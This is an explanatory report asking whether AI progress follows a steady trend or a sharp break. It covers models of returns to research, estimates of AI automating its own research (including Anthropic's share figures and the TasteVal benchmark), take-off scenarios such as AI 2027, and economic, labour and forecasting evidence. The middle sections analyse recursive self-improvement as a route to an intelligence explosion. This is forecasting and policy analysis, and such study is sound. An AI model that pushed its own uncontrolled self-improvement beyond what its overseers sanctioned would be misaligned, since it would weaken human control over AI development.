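Steady growth would be less likely if a broad measure that was not yet near its maximum score had risen sharply during the same six months. Epoch AI's index shows no such rise up to September, though that covers only about half the period. The order in which the problems were solved could also count against steady growth. If growth is steady, models should produce partial results and solve easier problems first, whereas a jump in ability would let one new model solve problems of every difficulty on which its predecessor had made no progress.

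The most direct check would be to run models from 2025 on the 32 problems, with as many attempts as the successful models had. The 2025 models finished training before anyone published the solutions, so they could not recall them. If their success rates were low but rose from one model to the next, the burst would be a threshold effect. If they failed completely and the next model succeeded easily, that would mean ability had jumped.

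## Could AI that does AI research turn a trend into a break?

Up to autumn 2026, general measures of AI ability fit a faster trend better than a break, but people still directed most AI research during that time. Many forecasts of a break rest on the runaway loop described earlier, in which AI takes over the research. Shah and colleagues quote the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1959 predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. Such an explosion depends on AI adding research effort faster than new ideas get harder to find.

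### The research-growth equation

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth:

*growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ*

- *A* is the level of technology, here the efficiency of software. When *A* doubles, a program needs half as much computing power for the same result. Its growth rate is its proportional increase per year.
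- *I* is the research input, such as the number of researchers.
- *θ* (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- *β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 1, a research team of fixed size sees its growth rate halve each time *A* doubles.
- *λ* (lambda) measures how well research effort adds up. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. A lower value means that they partly duplicate one another's work.

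The returns to research, *r*, equal *λ* divided by *β*. When technology and research input both grow steadily, *r* is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of input.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *I* equals *A* multiplied by a constant, *c*, for the stock of chips. The equation becomes:

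*growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)*

If *λ* is larger than *β*, *r* is above 1 and growth speeds up as *A* rises, so that in the model *A* reaches infinity on a finite date. If *r* is below 1, software keeps improving but ever more slowly. If *r* is exactly 1, it doubles at regular intervals.

Each doubling takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the one before. Setting *β* to 1 makes *λ* equal to *r*. At *r* = 0.83, the estimate for computer chess, each doubling takes about 12 per cent longer than the last. At *r* = 1.2, each takes about 13 per cent less time, so even an unlimited number of doublings would take just under eight times as long as the first. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

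| Improvement in software efficiency | Time at r = 0.83 | Time at r = 1 | Time at r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 times (5 doublings) | 3.2 years | 2.5 years | 1.9 years |
| About 1,000 times (10 doublings) | 9 years | 5 years | 2.9 years |
| About 1 million times (20 doublings) | 38 years | 10 years | 3.6 years |
| Infinite | Never | Never | 3.9 years |

After one year, efficiency has risen 3.7-fold in the slowest case and 4.5-fold in the fastest, a gap that poor data could easily hide. No real program can become infinitely efficient, so the practical question is how many doublings happen before something stops them. The value of *β* also matters. Erdil and colleagues' figure for chess is 0.48 rather than 1, which would make each doubling take only about 6 per cent longer than the last.

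### Is r above 1?

The chess estimate rests on the best data. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, publish its strength and the number of tests they run each day. Erdil and colleagues had little more than an average rate of improvement for the other four fields they studied.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives a newer estimate for AI and compares it with earlier ones. These include estimates by Davidson and Houlden of Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, and by Ho and Whitfill for Epoch AI. The researchers calculated their ranges in different ways.

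| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming (a method of planning) | 1.08 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Programs that solve logic problems | 3.54 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
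| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.5 to 2.5 |

Only the chess estimate is below 1, but six of the eight ranges include values both above and below 1. Epoch AI chose 1.25 for its economic model, *GATE* (2025).

The estimate depends heavily on the method. A common shortcut is to divide the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of the research input. For chess, the shortcut gives 2.4, almost three times the figure Erdil and colleagues got from a full statistical fit. Tadepalli uses the shortcut for AI, comparing a 2.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency with a 2.4-fold yearly rise in research staff. Published estimates of the efficiency gain differ by up to a factor of ten.

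### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

The equation treats research as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

In Tadepalli's alternative model, a take-off happens only if the cost of running AI falls fast enough and the share of research tasks it can do also grows fast enough. Lower costs alone are not enough, because the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If AI learns new tasks without becoming cheaper to run, the same chips have to cover more work and the AI workforce does not grow.

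Each condition has its own version of *r*, which has to exceed 1. For the cost of running AI, *r* is 1.07, as shown in the table. For the range of tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate 3.45, assuming that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work that people still do. The previous section's doubts about messy work apply to that assumption. Of 200,000 simulations with varied inputs, 49 per cent produced a take-off, though Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability. Running costs were the tighter limit in 80 per cent of the simulations. A planner who tracks only time horizons may therefore be tracking the condition that AI is more likely to have met already.

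### The missing experiments

Neither model includes the computing power that researchers need for experiments, and adding AI researchers does not increase that power. Epoch AI estimates that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and the final training of its models took 10 per cent.

How much a shortage of chips would slow AI researchers depends on whether careful planning can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied this using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, researchers and computing power can replace each other, which would allow a take-off even with a fixed supply of chips. When they accounted for how large the leading models had become, they found that research requires both, so a shortage of chips would hold it back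 no matter how many researchers there were.

The omission also affects the estimates of *r*. Companies bought more chips while they hired more people. If the chips produced part of the progress, an estimate that counts only people overstates how much the people contributed.

Another problem is that many past improvements in algorithms helped mainly in very large training runs (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). If that continues, better algorithms would help little with a fixed stock of chips, because nobody could train the larger models that benefit from them.

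### How much AI research does AI do now?

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), Favaro and Wright of Anthropic estimate that Claude, the company's model, led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February, with people supervising the work. Tadepalli says they sorted the company's work into 378 categories, weighted each by staff time and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, and the company published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings.

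A share of the work is not the same as a speed-up. If research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, and AI does its share instantly, then:

*largest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share done by AI)*

When the share is 26 per cent, the limit is 1.35 times the old pace. It rises to 2 times at 50 per cent, 10 times at 90 per cent and 100 times at 99 per cent. A steadily rising share could therefore have little effect on the pace for a long time and then increase it greatly, which would be a threshold effect.

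The 26 per cent leaves out help with work that people lead, and that help seems to matter more at present. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found a twofold speed-up at Anthropic and attributes roughly 80 per cent of it to AI, mostly through its help to researchers. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as a cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise describes an AI that designs its own successor unaided as a future possibility, and "not inevitable".

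Anthropic's staff have reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. The company estimates that they would need to be roughly 40 times as productive to double the overall pace of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that speeding up researchers fivefold would be enough. This disagreement is another form of the dispute about experiments, because faster researchers help less when they have to wait for chips to run experiments on.

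### TasteVal's comparison with human experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured whether AI can get more out of each experiment. AI models worked on eight research problems, such as choosing training data. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent carried them out. Each attempt could use one advanced chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem was the standard for judging the models.

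Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An efficiency of 2.3 means reaching the same score with less than half the computing time. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025. Before that, it doubled every 14 months.

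These results weaken the bottleneck objection, because a researcher who needs half as many experiments gains as much as one whose chips run twice as fast. But the quality of the final results improved at a steady rate, doubling about every 15 months from 2023 to 2026. The models have therefore become much quicker at reaching good results without improving the final results at the same rate.

Jaffe and Sherburn also used an AI to classify 540 of the models' final entries by originality. None contained a newly invented component, but neither did any of the human entries, so the problems may not have required one. When the researchers hid the scoring rule on four problems, the efficiency of two Claude models fell by half or more, although the sample was too small to be sure of the drop. The test also did not include choosing which problem to study, where good judgement may matter most.

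### What the evidence says about r

Anthropic's 26 per cent and TasteVal's 2.3 both measure how much AI adds to research input, *I*, not *r*. If *r* is 0.83, each doubling could still take longer than the last even if AI did all the research and planned every experiment better than people do.

An early speed-up gives some evidence about *λ*, because input has risen while technology has barely moved. The effect of *β* appears only later, after researchers have used up the easier ideas. A company could therefore see its pace of progress double in the first year of automation and still not know whether that pace would last.

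Cunningham and colleagues come closer to a direct test by asking how much each improvement in AI adds to the research behind the next one. They take *r*, the growth in software efficiency relative to the growth in research inputs, to be about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. Making software 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's index. For progress to sustain itself, each point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent (1 ÷ 6.5).

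Claude gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8 in 2026. If it made researchers four times as productive over that period, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent, which is too little to turn the trend into a break. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold increase is very likely an overestimate, but they also think the gain per point is rising.

Their conclusion depends heavily on *r*. With Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89, the threshold falls to about 8 per cent, and the reported gains would already just meet it. With the chess estimate, the threshold rises to about 19 per cent.

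### The case for a take-off

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a take-off in which AI automates coding and then research at a leading company during 2027, and superintelligence follows within a year. The group has since built a quantitative forecast, the AI Futures Model. Jaffe and Sherburn ran the model and got a 51 per cent chance that better research judgement alone could sustain a take-off, and a median date of mid-2030 for superintelligence. With TasteVal's faster trend, the chance rose to 88 per cent and the median date moved to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that judgement improves as quickly in large-scale research as it does on problems that fit on a single chip.

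Forethought's researchers base their case on the returns to research. In 2025, Eth and Davidson estimated that *r*, a measure of these returns, is between 1 and 4 for AI software. Also in 2025, Moorhouse and MacAskill thought AI would more likely than not bring at least a century's worth of technological progress within a decade.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) answer the objection that chips are limited. More capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data, which improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues show that these loops add to the software loop, so progress can sustain itself even when software alone would not be enough. Such a take-off would probably be slower, because companies have to build factories and power stations.

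A break could happen even if *r* does not exceed 1, because automation could add a lot of research effort at once. If automation made researchers a hundred times as fast, and the relation behind Redwood Research's guess still held at that scale, progress would become about seven times as fast. Anthropic's estimate implies that progress would become a little over twice as fast. At *r* = 0.83, the thousandfold improvement that takes nine years in the earlier table would take about 15 months on Redwood Research's figure and nearly four years on Anthropic's. The comparison is rough, but in this example the size of the initial speedup matters more than whether growth later speeds up or slows down.

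### Why an acceleration might stop

Acceleration can also stop before it puts AI far ahead of the trend. At *r* = 1.2 and with no initial push, five doublings take 23 months instead of the 30 they would take at a steady pace. If progress then returned to its old rate, AI would be only seven months ahead of the trend. If the acceleration lasted for ten doublings, AI would be about two years ahead.

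Cunningham and colleagues consider such a "growth spurt" likely, because AI helps with some parts of research much more than others. If two processes each use half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them, it can at most halve the total. Some processes are also close to their limits. For example, a program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

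Diminishing returns could also set in if AI mainly makes many small adjustments. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare AI research to picking apples, where AI quickly gathers all the fruit it can reach and then has to wait until it can reach higher. TasteVal's results fit this picture so far, since the best entries mostly combined or adapted known methods. But *r* measured over a period of human research already includes the effect of easy ideas running out, so this objection needs evidence that AI exhausts its ideas faster than people do.

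An acceleration might also be limited to work that a computer can check, which includes much of AI research. AI would then get better at managing a hospital or negotiating a treaty no faster than before. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though a narrow system might discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, which would help it in all kinds of work.

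In August 2025, METR published forecasts of the chance that effective computing power, which combines chips with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median forecast was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. Both figures are above the 4 per cent at which the contingency plan in the earlier example pays for itself, provided that an acceleration of that size would cause the losses the plan is meant to prevent.

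## Does rapid progress in AI produce a break in the economy and society?

A take-off inside a few AI companies would change little elsewhere until other people used the new systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption will take decades, as it did with electricity and the internet. They use "normal" to mean that people and institutions will set the pace at which AI changes the world, however quickly laboratories improve it, and not that the changes will be minor.

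### Why fast progress could have slow effects

Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's path into stages. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on their essay, Narayanan gives an example of AI at each stage.

| Stage | Example | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods and capabilities | Large language models | Computing power and ideas |
| Innovation, which turns them into products | An AI code editor | Making the product reliable |
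| Early adoption | Individuals who create simple apps with AI | Skills, habits and cost |
| Adaptation by organisations and society | Extreme personalisation | Contracts, laws and the layout of work |

A model may be able to do a task but not reliably enough for a product, so test scores are a poor measure of usefulness. Where mistakes are dangerous, buyers have good reason to adopt AI slowly. One of the essay's examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that many hospitals had adopted before an outside study found that it missed two-thirds of cases.

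Adaptation usually takes longest. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many put one large motor where the steam engine had stood, and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

Suppose an AI system released tomorrow could raise output by 20 per cent in any office that reorganised around it, and 5 per cent of offices did so each year. National office output would grow by about one extra percentage point a year for 20 years. The sudden jump in capability would therefore produce a modest rise in the economy's growth rate.

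### Objections and replies

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that gradual effects do not make a technology ordinary. The version on the forum LessWrong calls inferring one from the other a non sequitur. But oliviahelens also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. For an employment ministry, that concession matters more than the dispute over whether to call AI "normal".

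Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. If so, planners cannot rely much on the history of either technology, but they also have no more reason to expect sudden change than slow change.

A more serious objection is that AI may not need a long adaptation stage. Factories had to change to use electric motors because a motor could not learn the job of a steam engine's operator. If an AI could learn on the job like a new employee, offices could use it without reorganizing. The loop in which AI improves AI also needs very few adopters, because the companies that build the systems would use them themselves.

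Narayanan and Kapoor replied to their critics in September 2025 with a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argued that a middle ground between their view and the *AI 2027* team's is hard to find because people committed to one worldview struggle to understand the other. Elsewhere, they discuss self-improving AI and say that better technical design cannot remove the outside obstacles to building and using powerful systems. They add that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

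The evidence on how fast people take up new AI abilities supports both the case for a continuing trend and the case for a break. In August 2025 Sam Altman said that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users had been using its reasoning models on a given day, nearly a year after the first of them came out. The share then rose to 7 per cent within days, because GPT-5 had started choosing the model for users, who no longer had to change their habits.

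### Where the two camps agree

In July 2025, members of the AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists eleven points on which they agree. The central one concerns "strong AGI", meaning AI that learns, adapts and works on its own at least as well as the best people. Both teams expect AI to behave broadly like a normal technology before strong AGI exists. Both also accept that if companies build and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed.

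Much of the dispute is about dates. When they wrote the joint essay, the three *AI 2027* contributors had median forecasts of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They also doubt that anyone can develop strong AGI in a laboratory, because they think it would have to learn from use in the real world, which takes time.

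The two teams largely agreed about the years before 2029. They thought AI could reach top scores on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They expected that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs and AI would not discover new science independently. The mathematical results of 2026 already cast doubt on that last forecast, although whether they contradict it depends on how much human guidance "independently" allows.

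Both teams want governments to hire technical experts, require AI developers to be open about safety, and watch for rapid progress that a company keeps secret. In foresight terms, these are no-regret moves, at least across two otherwise very different futures.

### Economists' tests for a break in growth

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that economic growth was about to accelerate sharply. Whether it does depends on how easily information can replace other goods and inputs. If the price of computing halves and people buy more than twice as much, computing takes a larger share of spending, so the fastest-improving part of the economy comes to matter more. If they buy less than twice as much, computing's share shrinks, as food's did when farming became more productive.

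Nordhaus checked whether productivity and wages were growing faster, whether more income was going to the owners of capital, and whether computers and software made up a rising share of that capital. Most of the indicators did not fit an approach to explosive growth. A few moved in that direction, but so slowly that explosive growth would be many decades away.

Nordhaus's data predate the AI boom. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that investment in data centres and their equipment has risen sharply, which is the kind of change Nordhaus's test of the capital stock is meant to detect. But memory chip prices have also risen sharply, whereas Nordhaus's mechanism relies on computing getting cheaper.

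Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates the gain directly:

*productivity gain = share of tasks AI takes over × average cost saved on those tasks*

Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20 per cent of the work in the American economy, and assumed that companies would find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of that within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. With an average saving of 14.4 per cent on those tasks, productivity would rise by 0.66 per cent over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

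Both inputs come from studies of early tools and may be too low. If companies automated the whole 20 per cent and saved twice as much, the gain would be 5.8 per cent, or nearly 0.6 percentage points a year, which would still be an ordinary boom. The formula can produce a break only if AI takes over most work, but it leaves out gains from anything AI might invent.

Other models allow for this. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defines explosive growth as world output rising by 30 per cent a year, which would double it every 2.6 years. In a normal economy, companies can build more machines but not more workers, so each extra machine adds less output than the one before. If AI and robots could do the workers' jobs, companies could build their workforce too. Suppose every euro of such machines produced 50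 cents of output a year, and their owners reinvested a fifth of it. The stock of machines would then grow by 10 per cent a year, before wear and tear. If AI also did research, output per euro of machines would keep rising and growth would accelerate.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones describe the main obstacle to such a break. An essential task that is hard to improve limits the growth of everything that depends on it. Economists' estimates differ widely mainly because they make different assumptions about how much work will still need people.

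### What the American figures show

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 per cent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4 per cent. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to consumer spending, software investment and the construction of AI infrastructure. Building a data centre adds to output even if nobody puts it to productive use, so this growth is not yet evidence that AI makes the economy more productive. The growth rate is also volatile, having fallen from 4 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.2 per cent in the fourth.

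Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, comes closer to measuring what people gain from using AI. The table combines figures from CME Group's *US* page of economic releases, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), and Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The yearly figure for the third quarter of 2026 is from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and the long-run average is from The Productivity Institute.

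| Period | Productivity growth, annual rate |
|---|---|
| Average, late 2019 to third quarter of 2025 | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2.2% |
| Second quarter of 2026 alone | 1.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone | 3.6% |
| Year to second quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Between the second and third quarters, the quarterly rate more than doubled to 3.6 per cent, while the yearly rate slipped to 2.1 per cent. A writer could therefore claim either a boom or a steady trend by choosing which rate to quote. The yearly rate is the better guide, and it is almost the same as the average since 2019.

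Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI has had a small effect on total productivity so far, and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. They still expect large, lasting gains eventually. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, so it does not cover the third quarter. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) reports Federal Reserve research attributing much of the improvement to investment and heavier use of equipment and labour.

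Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reads the figures more hopefully. In the second quarter, output rose at a rate of 1.7 per cent and hours worked at only 0.3 per cent, which the lab sees as a sign of a structural shift that may include early effects of AI. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, but the effect is not clear in national data. The next downturn would help show whether the gains are structural, because gains from working staff and machines harder tend to disappear when demand falls.

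National figures are slow to reveal a modest change. Suppose quarterly growth typically misses its underlying trend by 2.5 points in either direction. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of quarters, so an analyst who wants the average to stand two typical errors above the old trend needs:

*number of quarters = (2 × 2.5 ÷ rise in annual growth)²*

| Rise in annual growth | Time before the change is clear |
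|---|---|
| 0.4 points, as in Shell's Surge scenario | 39 years |
| 1 point | About 6 years |
| 1.6 points, as in BCG's AI Abundance scenario | About 2.5 years |
| 10 points | One quarter |

The calculation is simplified, because real errors are not independent and statisticians later revise the data. Still, it shows that an explosion in growth would be visible almost at once, and there is no sign of one. The "growth breakout" that BlackRock thinks conceivable, however, could already have begun without anyone being able to prove it.

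### Young workers in three countries

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work AI could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Almost half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

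Experienced workers show no similar gap, and total employment at the firms rose by about 6 per cent. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks.

The Banque de France found that generative AI's first effects on the labour market are falling on young people (*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, 2026). But Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI is driving the decline in youth hiring, according to Head Topics (*StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026).

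| Country | Young people in jobs exposed to AI | Young people in less exposed jobs | Wider effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Employment down about 11% | Employment up about 10% | No widespread job losses |
| France | Larger fall in permanent hiring since late 2022 | Smaller fall, or none | No discernible fall in total headcount |
| Canada | Hiring down | Hiring also down | No broad evidence that AI substantially cut hiring |

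The studies reach different conclusions because of the jobs less exposed to AI. If young people struggle to find work as cooks as well as programmers, a weak economy is a more likely explanation than AI. The studies also differ in whether they measure hiring or the number of people employed, and a fall in hiring takes time to reduce that number.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the American gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Part of the gap opened before ChatGPT, around the pandemic. However, it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States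 and Britain.

The young workers' gap reached 15 per cent in the 32 months to July 2025, growing by about half a point a month. It then grew slightly more slowly, by four points in 11 months. At METR's January estimate of the doubling time, the task time horizon would have grown about sixfold in those 11 months. Although the gap's cause is uncertain, so far it looks like a change of slope that began around 2023 and has not steepened as AI improved, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

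### Software flaws and mathematical careers

Software security has changed faster. The number of software vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck in Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. If the count had previously been growing by 20 per cent a year, for example, it would have taken nearly four years to double, so this increase would have put it about three years ahead of trend.

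The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 per cent, but the number that defenders had to deal with urgently at least doubled because the total number of recorded flaws grew. At 1.4 per cent, fewer than 50,000 flaws would include under 700 exploited ones, while 100,000 would include 1,400. Attackers may also exploit some of the newly recorded flaws later.

More recorded flaws do not necessarily mean less secure software, because most of the flaws existed before anyone found them. Using AI to find them makes software safer if maintainers fix them quickly, but leaves a public list of weaknesses if they cannot keep up. The bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to fixing them, which depends on staff, budgets and how quickly customers install updates.

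In mathematics, the sudden rise in solved problems has changed what young researchers expect from their careers. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of MIT surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). About 70 per cent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

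Almost all respondents answered the survey before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, and before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. A later survey might have found more pessimism, but worried researchers may also have been more likely to reply. The survey measures expectations, not lost jobs, and universities also employ mathematicians to teach. Still, these expectations could lead talented students to leave the subject before any university has cut a post.

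### When a field breaks and the average does not

How much one field moves a national average depends on its size:

*effect on the average = the field's share of the total × the change in the field*

Output per worker in the American information sector, which covers publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing, rose by 13.7 per cent in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.2 per cent in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). Growth in the sector has averaged 7.7 per cent a year since 2010.

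The sector employs only 1.8 per cent of workers, but the bank's data imply that each produced about four times as much as the average worker in early 2024, so it accounts for roughly 7 per cent of output. Growing 6 percentage points faster than usual would then add about 0.4 points to national productivity growth. AI tools may not fully explain the faster growth, because the sector includes data centres, which produce a great deal with few employees.

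The table compares this with three other cases. The shares in those cases are assumptions for illustration.

| Field | Share of the total | Change in the field | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small profession | 0.1% of jobs | Half the jobs disappear | 0.05% fewer jobs |
| Young workers in exposed occupations | 3% of jobs | 19% below the level expected | 0.6% fewer jobs |
| Information sector | 7% of output | Productivity grows 6 points faster | 0.4 points more growth |
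| All office work | 40% of jobs | 10% of the jobs disappear | 4% fewer jobs |

Only the loss of a tenth of all office jobs would stand out clearly from the economy's normal ups and downs. A profession could lose half its members without visibly changing national employment figures.

A report that describes AI's effects only through GDP and total employment could call them a steady trend and be right about the averages. That may be enough for a finance ministry estimating tax revenue, but an education ministry deciding how many programmers to train needs the figures for entry-level hiring, which have already departed from their earlier trend in the United States and possibly in France.

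Looking at single fields can also mislead. A team that follows 200 occupations, each with a one-in-fifty chance of an unusual year, will find about four apparent breaks every year even if AI has no effect. It can guard against this by choosing the fields in advance and comparing each with similar fields less exposed to AI, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues do with occupations.

Size is also a poor guide to which fields deserve attention, because all the others depend on some small ones. Few people work in software security, but a flaw in a widely used program can halt hospitals, banks and ports on the same day. AI research also employs few people, but if AI speeds it up enough, the effects could eventually reach every field in the table.

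## Which framing has forecast AI better so far?

Forecasts about AI with specific dates go back to at least 1960, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasts with events. A forecaster who expected too little progress may have underestimated a steady exponential trend. Better arithmetic can correct that error, because extending the known trend would have given roughly the right answer. The forecaster may instead have missed a true break, which no extension of the trend would have predicted, so only contingency plans help.

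### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with results and found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

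Many of these forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. Todd joined it in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
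| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about both tests, but still did not expect FrontierMath scores in the nineties until 2030. Only the revenue forecast may prove too high. Todd's median for the leading developers at the end of 2026 was $225 billion.

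Todd gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the previous year's faster trend would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old pace and the new one. Todd also failed to appreciate that a rise in a test score from 2 to 4 per cent is about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent.

These misses are less independent than they look, because the same few models raised the scores on all the tests. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

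Forecasters did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median respondent to a survey about 2025 predicted a FrontierMath score of 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. The median was also about right for RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, respondents expected 88 per cent and the best model reached 81. In August 2025 Todd expected a lower FrontierMath score for the end of 2026 than these respondents had predicted for the end of 2025, so Todd's error was avoidable.

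### The forecasting tournaments

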